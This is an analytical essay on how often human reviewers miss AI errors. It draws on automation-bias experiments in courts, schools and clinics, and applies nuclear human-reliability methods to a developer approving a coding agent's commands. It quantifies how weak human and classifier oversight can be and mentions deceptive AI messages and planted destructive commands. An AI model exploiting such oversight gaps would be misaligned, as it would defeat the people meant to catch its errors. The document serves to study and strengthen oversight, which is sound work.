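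A study of courts gives a rough idea of how many errors reviewers may miss when they work quickly. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the other side can ask for a default judgment, and the court has to check that the request meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports that attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County spend about four minutes on each such request in debt cases. The researchers audited 92 requests and found six with a defect serious enough to rule out a judgment. The court had granted all six. In an experiment, law students working without AI and with up to ten minutes per case rejected 8 of 11 cases with defects of this kind.

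The extra minutes can't fully explain this result, because the students had also just had 80 minutes of training, worked through an explicit checklist and knew they were in a study. They were also more willing to object, and rejected 18% of the cases that had no such defect. On average they seem to have used only about six of their ten minutes. A fair test would give all the students the same training and checklist, but limit half of them to four minutes.

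That test would also have to account for unfinished reviews. When a student in the experiment ran out of time, the software marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. A shorter limit would therefore produce more misses even if students read just as carefully, because more items would pass unread. Workplaces where outputs go ahead automatically after a deadline have the same problem. Logging unfinished items separately shows how many misses come from the deadline and how many from hurried judgement.

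### Who appears to have made the output

Researchers can change the stated source of an output and nothing else. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. Some exercises deserved an 8, which made the suggestion too harsh, and others deserved a 2, which made it too lenient. The survey software randomly attributed the suggested grade to either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own grade.

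Teachers who saw the harsh grade labelled as a colleague's ended up an average of 1.39 points from the correct grade. Those who saw it labelled as an AI's ended up 1.59 points away, or 14% further. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. The 95% interval runs from about 8% to 36%, so the label clearly had an effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

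These average distances don't give the share of teachers who missed the error, because some teachers probably settled on a 6 or a 7. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or corrected it to an 8, the averages would mean that 46% kept the colleague's grade and 53% kept the AI's. Hiding the AI's involvement would have removed only a small part of the error. Teachers were well off the correct grade even when they thought a colleague had suggested the 5, although the list in front of them gave the answer.

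The label made no clear difference to lenient grades, where the average distance was 1.93 points for a colleague's grade and 1.81 for an AI's. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers defer to a harsh AI because it seems competent. But teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may partly have been justifying what they had already done.

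Every suggested grade in the experiment was wrong, so it could not measure how often teachers reject correct suggestions. If the AI label also keeps teachers from changing correct grades to wrong ones, it makes them less willing to object but no worse at judging whether a grade is right. Including some correct grades would show whether this happens. Asking teachers for a grade before and after they see the suggestion would also show how far it moved each of them. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, used a before-and-after design with 372 Danish doctors. The doctors saw a diagnostic signal labelled as either an AI prediction or a common dipstick test, with the same accuracy under both labels.

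### When the AI gets worse

Reviewers are supposed to notice when an AI system that has worked well for months starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten, with a recommendation for each sound. The participants believed the recommendations came from an AI that had been 96% accurate in testing, but the researchers had set them so that nine of the ten were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last.

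The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. This looks as if they became worse at catching errors, but it could have happened even if their ability never changed:

**accuracy = share of items the AI gets right × accuracy on those items + share it gets wrong × accuracy on those items**

The AI was always wrong in the last block, so the physicians' 58% accuracy there is their catch rate, and their miss rate was 42%. If they also caught 58% of the AI's errors in the first block, they must have been right 84% of the time when the AI was right, since 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 58% is about 81%. Physicians who kept to 84% and 58% throughout would show the same fall in accuracy, from 81% to 58%, because the AI made more errors in the last block.

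Participants' average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. After the experiment, just six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes. The researchers had paired each sound in the last block with the image of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken.

Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, a technique known as cognitive forcing that is meant to make people think for themselves. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's recommendation from the start. There were only 24 physicians in each group, so the true effect in that block could be anything from 27 percentage points worse to 2 points better. The experiment therefore can't establish that the technique is harmful,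 but a large benefit looks unlikely for this task.

These physicians' initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so they still recognised the sounds but then changed some of their correct answers to match the AI. Their confidence in their initial answers fell even though their accuracy didn't. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of a system they had been told was 96% accurate.

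The blocks always came in the same order, so the AI was at its worst when the physicians had been working longest. If tiredness or the mismatched images had caused the fall in accuracy, the first answers should have become less accurate too, but they stayed steady. However, only half of the group gave first answers, and a real fault might be harder to notice than this one because it could develop slowly over months or come and go.

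### When an AI helps with the checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation while disregarding evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. Part of the gap is the benefit of good advice, because the higher figures come from images with a correct suggestion rather than from unaided reading.

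Some organisations hope to lower their miss rate by giving reviewers an AI assistant. Shi and colleagues tested this on 3,957 items, which included household robots' plans, possibly deceptive messages from AI systems and questions of fact. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online, some of whom worked alone and some with AI help. One kind of help showed up to three possible answers, each with a short supporting argument. The next table compares groups of three raters, separating items that the model supplying the suggestions got right when it answered alone from those it got wrong. The two figures for items it got right can be calculated from the others.

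| | Right without help | Right with AI suggestions | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items the model got right (65.3%) | 76% | 84% | +7.3 |
| Items the model got wrong (34.7%) | 36.7% | 20.6% | −16.1 |
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | −0.8 |

Overall accuracy barely moved, but raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Of the roughly 1,370 items that the model got wrong, raters got about 500 right without help and about 280 with it. The middle row matters most to anyone who relies on people to catch an AI's errors. On deception items where the model's preferred answer was wrong but the list also included the right one, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

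In the detailed version of the robot plan task, people caught 89.7% of the unsafe plans without suggestions and 81.2% with them, so the miss rate rose from 10% to 19%. With the suggestions, they also raised fewer false alarms on safe plans. The suggestions seem to have made people more willing to approve both safe and unsafe plans.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected the judgements for each condition in separate studies and can't show that participants were randomly assigned. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, so a few unusually careful raters could have affected the result. But more careful raters should have done better on all the items, and the unassisted raters did worse on those the model got right. A second kind of help, in which another model divided the task into parts and filled in most of the answers, produced much the same pattern.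 On items that model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

The court experiment had a much better outcome. Worledge and colleagues randomly gave some of their 66 law students an AI assistant, which judged whether a case met each legal requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. Students with the assistant judged 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, so they made a little over half as many errors. They also took 26% less time.

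Many of the errors that disappeared were false alarms. In 44 of the 204 case reviews, the request had a minor defect that the creditor could have corrected. Students caught 38 of these defects without the assistant and 39 with it, while their false alarms on the other 160 reviews fell from about 50 to about 29. They did catch six more of the 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much money (17 with the assistant and 11 without it), which is a big improvement but based on a small number of cases.

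The two assistants also differed greatly in accuracy. The one for the court was right about 93% of the time, while the model behind the suggestions was right on 65% of items. Suppose that AI help always raises people's accuracy by 7.3 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 16.1 points when the AI is wrong, as in the table. The overall effect would then be:

**change in accuracy = AI's accuracy × 7.3 − AI's error rate × 16.1**

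The net change in accuracy is zero when the AI is right 69% of the time. At 65%, people lose 0.8 points, and at 93% they gain about 5.7, close to the 5.3 points that Worledge and colleagues measured. This match may be a coincidence, since the tasks and the people were very different. But the calculation shows that an assistant can raise overall accuracy even while it makes people worse at catching its errors.

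The law students could also check the assistant's work by opening the page it quoted, for example to confirm the date of the last payment. The suggestions in the other study came with arguments, which a person without the relevant knowledge can't easily verify. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. The law students also had training and a narrow task, unlike the online raters. Nobody has varied these differences one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but even with quotations to check, some followed wrong recommendations on points that students without it got right.

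People can also trust an AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that showing professional radiologists an AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. An analyst therefore can't assume that automation bias will raise every miss rate by a standard amount. A test needs to measure people's accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong.

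### Adding effects and multiplying them

Reviewers at work may be tired, hurried and looking at AI advice all at once, but most experiments change only one or two conditions. Estimating the miss rate when conditions occur together therefore requires a rule for combining the separate results. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of errors when rested and unhurried, 30% when only tired, and 40% when only hurried. There are at least four reasonable ways to predict the percentage they will miss when both tired and hurried.

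| Rule | Calculation | Predicted miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the catch rates | 80% × (70 ÷ 80) × (60 ÷ 80) = 52.5% caught | 47.5% |
| Add the increases | 20% + 10% + 20% | 50% |
| Multiply the odds | 0.25 × 1.71 × 2.67 = 1.14 misses per catch | 53% |
| Multiply the miss rates | 20% × 1.5 × 2 | 60% |

Out of 500 wrong outputs, reviewers would miss between 238 and 300, depending only on which rule is used. Some manuals of human reliability analysis have analysts multiply the error rates, which is convenient when the rates are small but can give impossible results when they are large. If rested reviewers with plenty of time already missed 60% of wrong outputs, multiplying would give a miss rate of 180%.

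The same difficulty arises when someone applies a single effect to a different group of reviewers. In Anthropic's study, the miss rate rose from 83% early in the session to 95% late in it, which is 1.14 times as high. Equivalently, the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, which is 0.29 times as high. For reviewers who miss 30% of errors early in a session, applying the miss-rate ratio gives a late miss rate of 34%, while applying the catch-rate ratio gives 79%.

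An experiment can test the rules by randomly assigning reviewers to four groups: neither tired nor hurried, only tired, only hurried, and both. The miss rate in the last group then shows which rule's prediction is closest. In the example, distinguishing a 50% miss rate from a 60% one would require about 670 planted errors in each group, or nearly 2,700 in all, whereas fewer than 600 would be enough to detect the effect of tiredness alone.

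Sometimes no simple rule, such as adding or multiplying, can predict an effect in one situation from its size in another. In the Greek experiment, when the suggested grade was too harsh, labelling it as an AI's rather than a colleague's increased the teachers' average distance from the correct grade by 0.20 points, or 14%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the average distance was 1.93 points with the colleague's label. Adding the effect predicts 2.13 points with the AI label, and multiplying predicts 2.21, but the measured distance was 1.81. The lenient result is imprecise and could be compatible with a small increase, but Goulas and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the label's effects in the two situations. Schlicker and colleagues likewise found that the effect of judging first changed as the AI got worse.

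An organisation that only needs the miss rate for its night shift can avoid choosing a rule by planting errors during that shift, with the usual deadline and AI advice, and counting how many get through. It needs the four groups only if it also wants to know whether to spend money on shorter shifts or longer deadlines.

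## Predicting an error rate with human reliability methods

An organisation that hasn't yet given its developers a coding agent can't plant dangerous commands to measure how many they approve, so it has to predict the miss rate. Human reliability analysis (HRA) offers several methods for this, which differ in how they define the task and how they adjust its error rate for working conditions.

One case is enough to compare the methods. A developer who is short of sleep is approving an agent's commands at the end of a long day. Each prompt is a single line of text, and nothing highlights the dangerous part of a command. The agent waits for an answer, and no colleague checks the developer's decisions. The agent proposes a command that would destroy data the developer wants to keep. The analyst must estimate the probability that the developer approves it.

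### Breaking the task into steps

Boring and Gertman (2016), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, call THERP the most widely used HRA method. Alan Swain developed it at Sandia. THERP treats a task as a series of steps. For each step, the analyst finds the closest match in the THERP handbook's tables and multiplies its error probability by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10, depending on stress, the type of task and the person's experience.

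An event tree combines the steps, branching at each one into success and failure. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along every path that ends in failure, then adds up the results.

The developer has to read the prompt, recognise the danger and press the right key. Reading a prompt and pressing a key are routine, repetitive operations, for which Boring and Gertman quote THERP error probabilities of 0.003 to 0.01. An analyst might use 0.01 for failing to read the prompt and 0.003 for pressing the wrong key.

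Recognising the danger is more like checking another person's work. The handbook's final edition (1983) gives the probability of missing an error in a routine check as 0.1 with written materials and 0.2 without them. The probability is 0.05 for a one-off check when something has alerted the checker, 0.01 when the checker takes an active part, for example by making a measurement, and 0.001 when the checker's own safety depends on the equipment. The developer has no checklist and is in no physical danger, so 0.2 fits best.

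THERP has no multiplier for tiredness, so the analyst has to treat it as a form of stress. Doubling every value gives this result:

| Step that fails | Table value | Doubled | Contribution to the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Recognising the danger | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.392 |
| Pressing the right key | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.98 × 0.6 × 0.006 = 0.004 |
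| Any of the three | | | 0.42 |

Almost all of the predicted 42% comes from the checker value, which is very uncertain. The handbook gives it an error factor of 5, meaning the analyst divides and multiplies the value by 5 to get the lower and upper bounds. For a value of 0.2, the bounds are 0.04 and 1.

The result also depends on how well the table entry matches the task. Boring and Gertman illustrate this with a concert pianist playing the first movement of Mozart's K.453, which has 3,996 critical keystrokes. At THERP's rates for routine repetitive operations, the pianist would play between 12 and 40 wrong notes in every performance. Each keystroke resembles the operation in the table, but the table's rates describe operators who hadn't spent months rehearsing one sequence.

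### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% (20% of 20%) only if the second is no more likely to miss an error that the first has missed. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the second reviewer's miss rate on the errors the first missed. In the formulas, *P* is the second reviewer's miss rate on all errors.

| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer's miss rate if *P* = 0.2 | Errors both miss |
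|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *P* | 0.20 | 4.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19*P*) ÷ 20 | 0.24 | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*P*) ÷ 7 | 0.31 | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + *P*) ÷ 2 | 0.60 | 12.0% |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 20.0% |

With high dependence, the pair misses 12% of errors, three times as many as simple multiplication predicts. The handbook's table of checker values gives a second checker of a routine task a failure probability of 0.5, so the pair would miss a similar share, 10%. The table counts no benefit from a third checker.

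The analyst still has to choose a level of dependence. Boring and Gertman reproduce a worksheet from a later method, SPAR-H, that bases the choice mainly on who acts, when and where. Two actions by the same crew, close together in time and in the same place, have complete dependence. If the crews are different, the dependence is moderate, and it falls to low if time also passes between the actions. By this rule, a colleague from the same team who glances at the same screen a moment later would catch none of the errors the first person missed.

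Anthropic's experiment with planted commands allows a rough test of the formulas, although one of its two checks was an automated classifier. The testers approved 86.4% of all dangerous commands, but 94.8% (110 of 116) of those the classifier had missed. With an overall miss rate of 86.4%, the formulas give a miss rate for those commands of 88% under moderate dependence, 93% under high dependence and 100% under complete dependence. The observed 94.8% lies between high and complete dependence, even though a person and a program have less in common than two colleagues. Because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands, the data are also compatible with high dependence, but moderate dependence falls just outside the plausible range.

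The formulas can give an impossible result if the checks are entered in the wrong order. With the same figures and high dependence, starting with the classifier gives a miss rate for the pair of 0.110 × 0.932, or about 10%, which matches Anthropic's figures. Starting with the tester gives 0.864 × 0.555, or 48%, which is impossible because the classifier alone missed only 11%. When one check is much better than the other, the analyst should start the calculation with the better one, regardless of which comes first in practice.

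### Multiplying the conditions

In the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jeremy Williams introduced in the 1980s, the analyst matches the whole task to one of a short list of generic tasks, without having to break it into steps. The analyst then picks the conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum factor by which it can multiply the error probability, and the analyst judges what proportion of that effect applies.

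**HEP = generic value × product of [(factor − 1) × assessed proportion + 1]**

Approving commands could count as a routine, highly practised, rapid task, which has a generic value of 0.02. A signal that is hard to pick out from its background has a factor of 10. If the analyst judges that 0.4 of this effect applies, the multiplier is (10 − 1) × 0.4 + 1, or 4.6. A shortage of time to catch the error has a factor of 11. The agent waits for approval, but the developer wants to finish work for the day, so the analyst might set the proportion at 0.2, for a multiplier of 3.

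**0.02 × 4.6 × 3 = 0.28**

Tiredness hardly affects the result. HEART's factor for disrupted sleep is only 1.1, so applying it in full would raise the prediction to 0.30.

The choice of generic task matters far more. HEART also lists a fairly simple task done quickly or with little attention, and gives it a value of 0.09. This description fits the developer at least as well, but applying the same two conditions gives 1.24, which can't be a probability.

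The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human method (SPAR-H) has a correction for this problem. It starts from two nominal error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst rates eight factors, such as available time, stress, training and fitness for duty, and multiplies the nominal probability by the number assigned to each rating.

Judging a command is a diagnosis, so the developer starts at 0.01. On one of the worksheets Boring and Gertman reproduce, degraded fitness has a multiplier of 5, a poor interface 10, high stress 2 and poor work processes 2. Together they make 200, which would give a miss rate of 2, or 200%. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, point out that SPAR-H's multiplication can exceed 1 in this way. When three or more factors make errors more likely,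 the analyst has to use a corrected formula:

**HEP = (nominal value × multiplier) ÷ [nominal value × (multiplier − 1) + 1]**

**(0.01 × 200) ÷ (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 0.67**

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of an error instead of its probability. The nominal odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 200 gives about 2 to 1, which is a probability of 0.67. The probability can never reach 1, however many bad conditions the analyst adds. The multipliers may still be wrong. SPAR-H treats its eight factors as independent, although its developers acknowledged that nobody knew whether they were.

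### Separating the mental functions

IDHEAS-ECA, which sorts failures by function, from detection to coordination between teams, also gives each function its own probability. Xing and colleagues calculate it in two stages. Three factors set a base value: how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Each of 17 other factors, such as fatigue, training and the design of the display, can then add a weight (*w*):

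**probability of failure in one function = base value × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] ÷ recovery factor**

The recovery factor is 1 unless the person has a real chance to notice the error and correct it in time. Xing and colleagues give no standard values for it and warn that the base values already reflect people checking their own or each other's work. The developer can't reverse the deletion, so the factor stays at 1.

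For detection, the manual has a base value of 0.05 when no alarm or instruction points to the problem and the person has to search for it. A target that doesn't stand out from its background has a weight of 3, and sleep deprivation has a weight of 2. Together they multiply the base value by 1 + (3 − 1) + (2 − 1) = 4, so the developer's probability of missing the danger is 0.05 × 4 = 0.20.

The one-line prompt also leaves out some of what the developer needs to know, such as how many files the command would delete. If a small portion of the key information is missing, the base value for understanding is 0.05. Sleep deprivation has a weight of only 1.21 here, which raises the probability of misunderstanding to 0.06. Rejecting the command is a simple decision and a simple action, and the manual's lowest values for these are 0.001 and 0.0001. Sleep deprivation raises both slightly, but they stay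 negligible. No other team is involved.

The developer rejects the command only if every function succeeds. The probability of at least one failure, which Xing and colleagues call *Pc*, is therefore:

**Pc = 1 − (0.80 × 0.94 × 0.999 × 0.9998) = 0.25**

A separate term, *Pt*, is the probability that the task takes longer than the time available, even when the person works at a normal pace. The two terms combine in the same way:

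**HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)**

The agent waits for an answer, so *Pt* is zero and the prediction remains 0.25. If commands instead ran automatically after 30 seconds, the developer could run out of time. Suppose judging a command took 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds, and the times followed a bell curve. The developer would then run out of time in about 11% of cases, and the HEP would rise to 0.33. Feeling hurried is counted among the weights in *Pc*, not in *Pt*.

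### Should the weights add or multiply?

Multiplying the two detection weights instead of adding them would give a combined weight of 6 rather than 4, and a detection failure probability of 0.30 rather than 0.20. The difference grows with each additional bad condition. For example, a lack of peer checking has a weight of 10. Adding it raises the combined weight to 13 and the probability to 0.65, while multiplying would give a combined weight of 60 and a probability of 3, which is impossible.

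The Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked Baweja and colleagues to examine the basis for the formula. They reviewed earlier methods and interviewed eight people who had developed or studied them. The few papers that had tested how conditions combine suggested adding their effects, but most existing methods multiply them. The developers had no strong opinions and generally explained their choice as historical convention.

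However, all but one of them believed that the conditions affect one another. Baweja and colleagues consider this a possible argument for multiplying. For example, a tired reviewer may depend more on a clear display than a rested one does, in which case tiredness and a poor display together would do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Xing and colleagues accept that a sum of weights won't always be a good estimate. Baweja and colleagues found no comparable method that divides its factors into base values and weights, and they recommend experiments that vary three factors at a time. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on people reviewing AI outputs, so neither adding nor multiplying has direct support for this case.

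### Starting from the context

With the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), the analyst starts with the working conditions, rather than choosing a task first and adjusting for its conditions afterwards, as in the methods above. The analyst rates nine conditions together, then judges how much control the person has over the work. Control ranges from "strategic", the most orderly kind, to "scrambled", the least orderly, for which the probability of error is between 0.1 and 1. According to Baweja and colleagues, CREAM was the only method they reviewed that accounts for conditions affecting one another.

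Analysts using A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA) look for an "error-forcing context", a combination of circumstances that makes the wrong action seem right. For instance, the developer may have approved forty harmless clean-up commands when the agent proposes another that looks the same and has a convincing explanation, but targets the wrong folder. Experts then estimate how likely an error is in that situation. This is useful because a particular run of prompts may account for most of the misses, and a general description such as "a tired developer" would not identify it.

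### Comparing the predictions with a measured rate

Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. The next table applies each prediction to the same 1,053 commands.

| | Miss rate | Dangerous commands caught |
|---|---|---|
| IDHEAS-ECA | 0.25 | about 790 |
| HEART | 0.28 | about 760 |
| THERP | 0.42 | about 620 |
| SPAR-H | 0.67 | about 350 |
| Measured | 0.86 | 143 |

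All four predictions are too optimistic. SPAR-H's predicted miss rate looks fairly close to the testers' actual rate, but it implies more than twice as many catches as they made. Anyone who based a safety plan on the IDHEAS-ECA prediction would expect more than five times as many catches as the testers made.

The comparison should also have favoured higher predictions, because the developer in the case is short of sleep, while Anthropic did not select its testers for being tired. But the developer has more at stake than the testers had, which could justify a somewhat lower prediction.

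One task isn't enough to establish which method is best, especially when the analyst already knows the measured rate. In a fairer test, analysts would record their predictions before anyone collected the data, as in some validation studies of nuclear operators.

The predictions also lack a false-alarm rate, which the analyst would have to estimate separately.

### How much depends on the analyst

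Two competent analysts can read the same description of the developer and choose different rows from the same table. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that analysts vary because their information is incomplete and they interpret the descriptions differently. The IDHEAS-ECA tables allow all of the following predictions for the tired developer:

| What the analyst decides | Predicted miss rate |
|---|---|
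| "Has to search" and "doesn't stand out" are the same difficulty, so only the first counts | 0.16 |
| They are separate difficulties, as in the calculation above | 0.25 |
| Nobody checks the developer's decisions, which is a staffing problem | 0.26 |
| Nobody checks the developer's decisions, which is a problem with work processes | 0.67 |
| As in the previous row, and a dangerous command is also an unfamiliar situation | 0.86 |

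The third and fourth rows both describe a lack of peer checking. The manual lists it under staffing, with a weight of 1.1, and again under work processes, with a weight of 10 for detection. Xing and colleagues use 1.1 as a placeholder when they have evidence that a condition makes errors more likely but no figures for how much. An analyst who looks under staffing first will therefore predict that the developer catches 74% of dangerous commands, while one who looks first under work processes will predict 33%.

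The last row depends on whether the situation is defined as answering a prompt, which the developer has done hundreds of times, or as facing a command that would destroy data, which may never have happened before. Under the second definition, the base values for detection, understanding and decision-making are higher, and the prediction matches the measured rate exactly.

That match is not evidence for the method, because a different explanation leads to the same number. Suppose the calculation that gave 0.25 is changed only by assuming that the developer has never learned how the agent tends to fail. The manual gives a weight of 14 to poor training in the limits and failure modes of a source of information, and adding it also raises the prediction to 0.86. An analyst who already knows the measured rate can reach it by assuming either a lack of checking and an unfamiliar situation or poor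 training, but can't tell from the rate which explanation is right.

A single rating can change SPAR-H's result even more. The agent waits as long as necessary, so an analyst could reasonably rate the available time as "expansive", which multiplies the nominal value by 0.01 and lowers the miss rate from 67% to 2%. That rating is sensible for an operator who uses spare time to investigate an alarm, but a developer who answers in two seconds doesn't benefit from the extra time. The analyst can't know which behaviour to expect without watching people do the job.

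THERP's predicted probability of a miss depends on the multiplier for stress. It is 0.21 without any adjustment, 0.42 with a multiplier of 2, 0.81 with a multiplier of 4, and 1 with a multiplier of 5.

### Trained operators and deliberate shortcuts

The tables were not designed for a developer working alone. THERP's values come from nuclear control rooms, weapons manufacturing, chemical plants and expert estimates. The lowest values in IDHEAS-ECA apply to a crew with supervision and peer checking, and its baseline for training is adequately trained professional staff. Xing and colleagues think their method could be useful outside the nuclear industry, but expect some new applications, such as cybersecurity, to need more detail than the present factors provide.

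This background probably explains part of the optimism. Boring and Gertman give 0.001 to 0.01 as the normal range for human error and describe anything from 0.1 to 1 as poor performance. An analyst used to those numbers may regard 0.25 as a harsh estimate and stop looking for further problems. It would be harsh for a control room, where operators have procedures, simulator training and colleagues who check them, and where a missed alarm might put their own lives at risk.

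Deliberate shortcuts are a larger gap. The calculations above assume that the developer is trying to review the command, and none of them has a value for somebody who has decided to approve everything. Swain and Guttmann do include a table for people who don't use written procedures, IDHEAS-ECA has weights for skipping self-checks, and the Electric Power Research Institute's Cause-Based Decision Tree lists deliberate violation as one of eight ways to fail. But these entries concern staff who sometimes depart from a required procedure, whereas approving prompts unread may be a developer's normal practice.

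An analyst can add the missing part with the formula for skipped reviews. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 20.6% of practitioners said they approve by default. If the same share of dangerous commands gets no real review, and THERP's 42% applies to the rest, the prediction rises to 54%:

**0.206 + (0.794 × 0.42) = 0.54**

To reach the measured 86%, about 77% of the testers would have had to approve without reviewing. That is possible in a paid study but far more than the survey suggests. Either people approve without reviewing much more often than they report, or those who do read the prompt miss the danger more than 40% of the time, the rate used in the event tree.

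### What a rough prediction is good for

Defenders of HRA can reply that analysts mainly need to know which risks are largest and what would reduce them. The ranking can still be right if every number is too low by a similar amount. Swain and Guttmann claim only that their probabilities should be adequate for comparing equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. Boring and Gertman include setting priorities and comparing alternatives among the reasons to calculate HEPs.

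The developer's employer might have money for either shorter shifts or a better prompt. To compare them, an analyst can remove one bad condition at a time and repeat the calculation. For the better prompt, the analyst adds a written checklist in the THERP row below, rates the interface as normal in the SPAR-H row, and assumes in the IDHEAS-ECA row that the dangerous part of the command stands out.

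| | Now | Rested developer | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| SPAR-H | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| IDHEAS-ECA | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA favour improving the prompt over changing the shifts, and THERP rates the two nearly level. HEART strongly favours the prompt, because disrupted sleep multiplies its predicted miss rate by at most 1.1, while a signal that is hard to pick out multiplies it by 4.6. The agreement between methods is more useful than any of their individual predictions, which range from 0.25 to 0.67, and is a reasonable basis for testing a new prompt before reorganising shifts.

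But the agreement has limited weight, because the methods share some of their origins. SPAR-H's nominal values, for example, come from THERP. The ranking also depends on tiredness and poor displays affecting developers in roughly the same proportion as they affect plant operators. None of the three calculations in the table would show whether most developers fail to read the prompt at all. If so, neither remedy will achieve much, and the employer should reduce the number of prompts instead.

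These methods are easier to defend as a way to find the causes of errors, which would be useful even without a final number. To use any of them properly, someone has to watch the work, list its steps and ask what could go wrong at each one. In the IDHEAS-ECA calculation, failing to notice the danger accounts for most of the predicted misses, so highlighting the dangerous part is a sensible first change. But when a prompt asks permission to run a setup script, the danger isn't in the visible text. An analyst would then have to say that key information is missing, which raises the base value for understanding from 0.05 to 0.2. Highlighting would no longer help, and the employer would need to show what the script does.

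Some decisions, however, require the error rate itself. An employer can't use a ranking of possible improvements to the prompt to decide whether to rely on human approval or pay for a system of backups instead.

Before calculating an error's probability in detail, analysts often assign it a deliberately pessimistic one to see whether the error could matter to the safety of the whole system. Boring and Gertman suggest 0.5 as an example. That is pessimistic for a nuclear operator, but it would have been too optimistic for someone approving an agent's commands in Anthropic's study. Until an organisation has its own measurements, it is safer to use 1 and ask whether the system would still be acceptable if the reviewer caught nothing.

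## The data behind the reliability methods and whether they transfer

All four predictions for the tired developer were lower than the miss rate Anthropic measured. Either the methods are inaccurate in general, or they fail here because approving an agent's commands is too different from the work they were built for. Tests on nuclear operators, whose errors the methods are supposed to predict, help distinguish these explanations.

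### Checking predictions against counts

Calibration means comparing a method's numbers with observed error counts and correcting them if they are wrong. One failure can't confirm or refute an HEP, but the HEPs for many tasks add up to an expected number of failures:

**expected failures = sum of the predicted HEPs**

**bias = expected failures ÷ observed failures**

Gore, Dukelow and colleagues made this comparison for ASEP, a shortened version of THERP, in *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (1995). They used records from the simulator exams that US nuclear operators take to requalify, in which operators failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1%. Four licensing examiners applied ASEP to a random sample of 162 tasks and to all 45 failures. Scaled up to all 4,071 tasks, their predictions implied 89.4 failures, about twice the actual number and a difference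 far larger than chance would explain.

So ASEP was too pessimistic about nuclear operators, whereas the predictions for the developer were too optimistic. Alan Swain had deliberately made ASEP somewhat pessimistic to allow for errors an analyst might overlook. But the bias was not the same for all tasks:

| Predicted HEP | Estimated number of tasks | Expected failures | Observed failures | Bias |
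|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.022 | 2,789 | 29.9 | 25 | 1.2 |
| 0.022 to 0.042 | 854 | 27.2 | 16 | 1.7 |
| 0.049 to 0.188 | 427 | 32.4 | 4 | 8.1 |

Operators failed 0.9% of the tasks that ASEP rated as most error-prone, compared with 1.9% of those in the middle group. Four failures are too few to prove that the method ranked these two groups in the wrong order, but its highest predictions were clearly much too high. The predictions still contained some information, since Gore and colleagues rejected, at a significance level of about 1%, the hypothesis that they were unrelated to the true failure rates.

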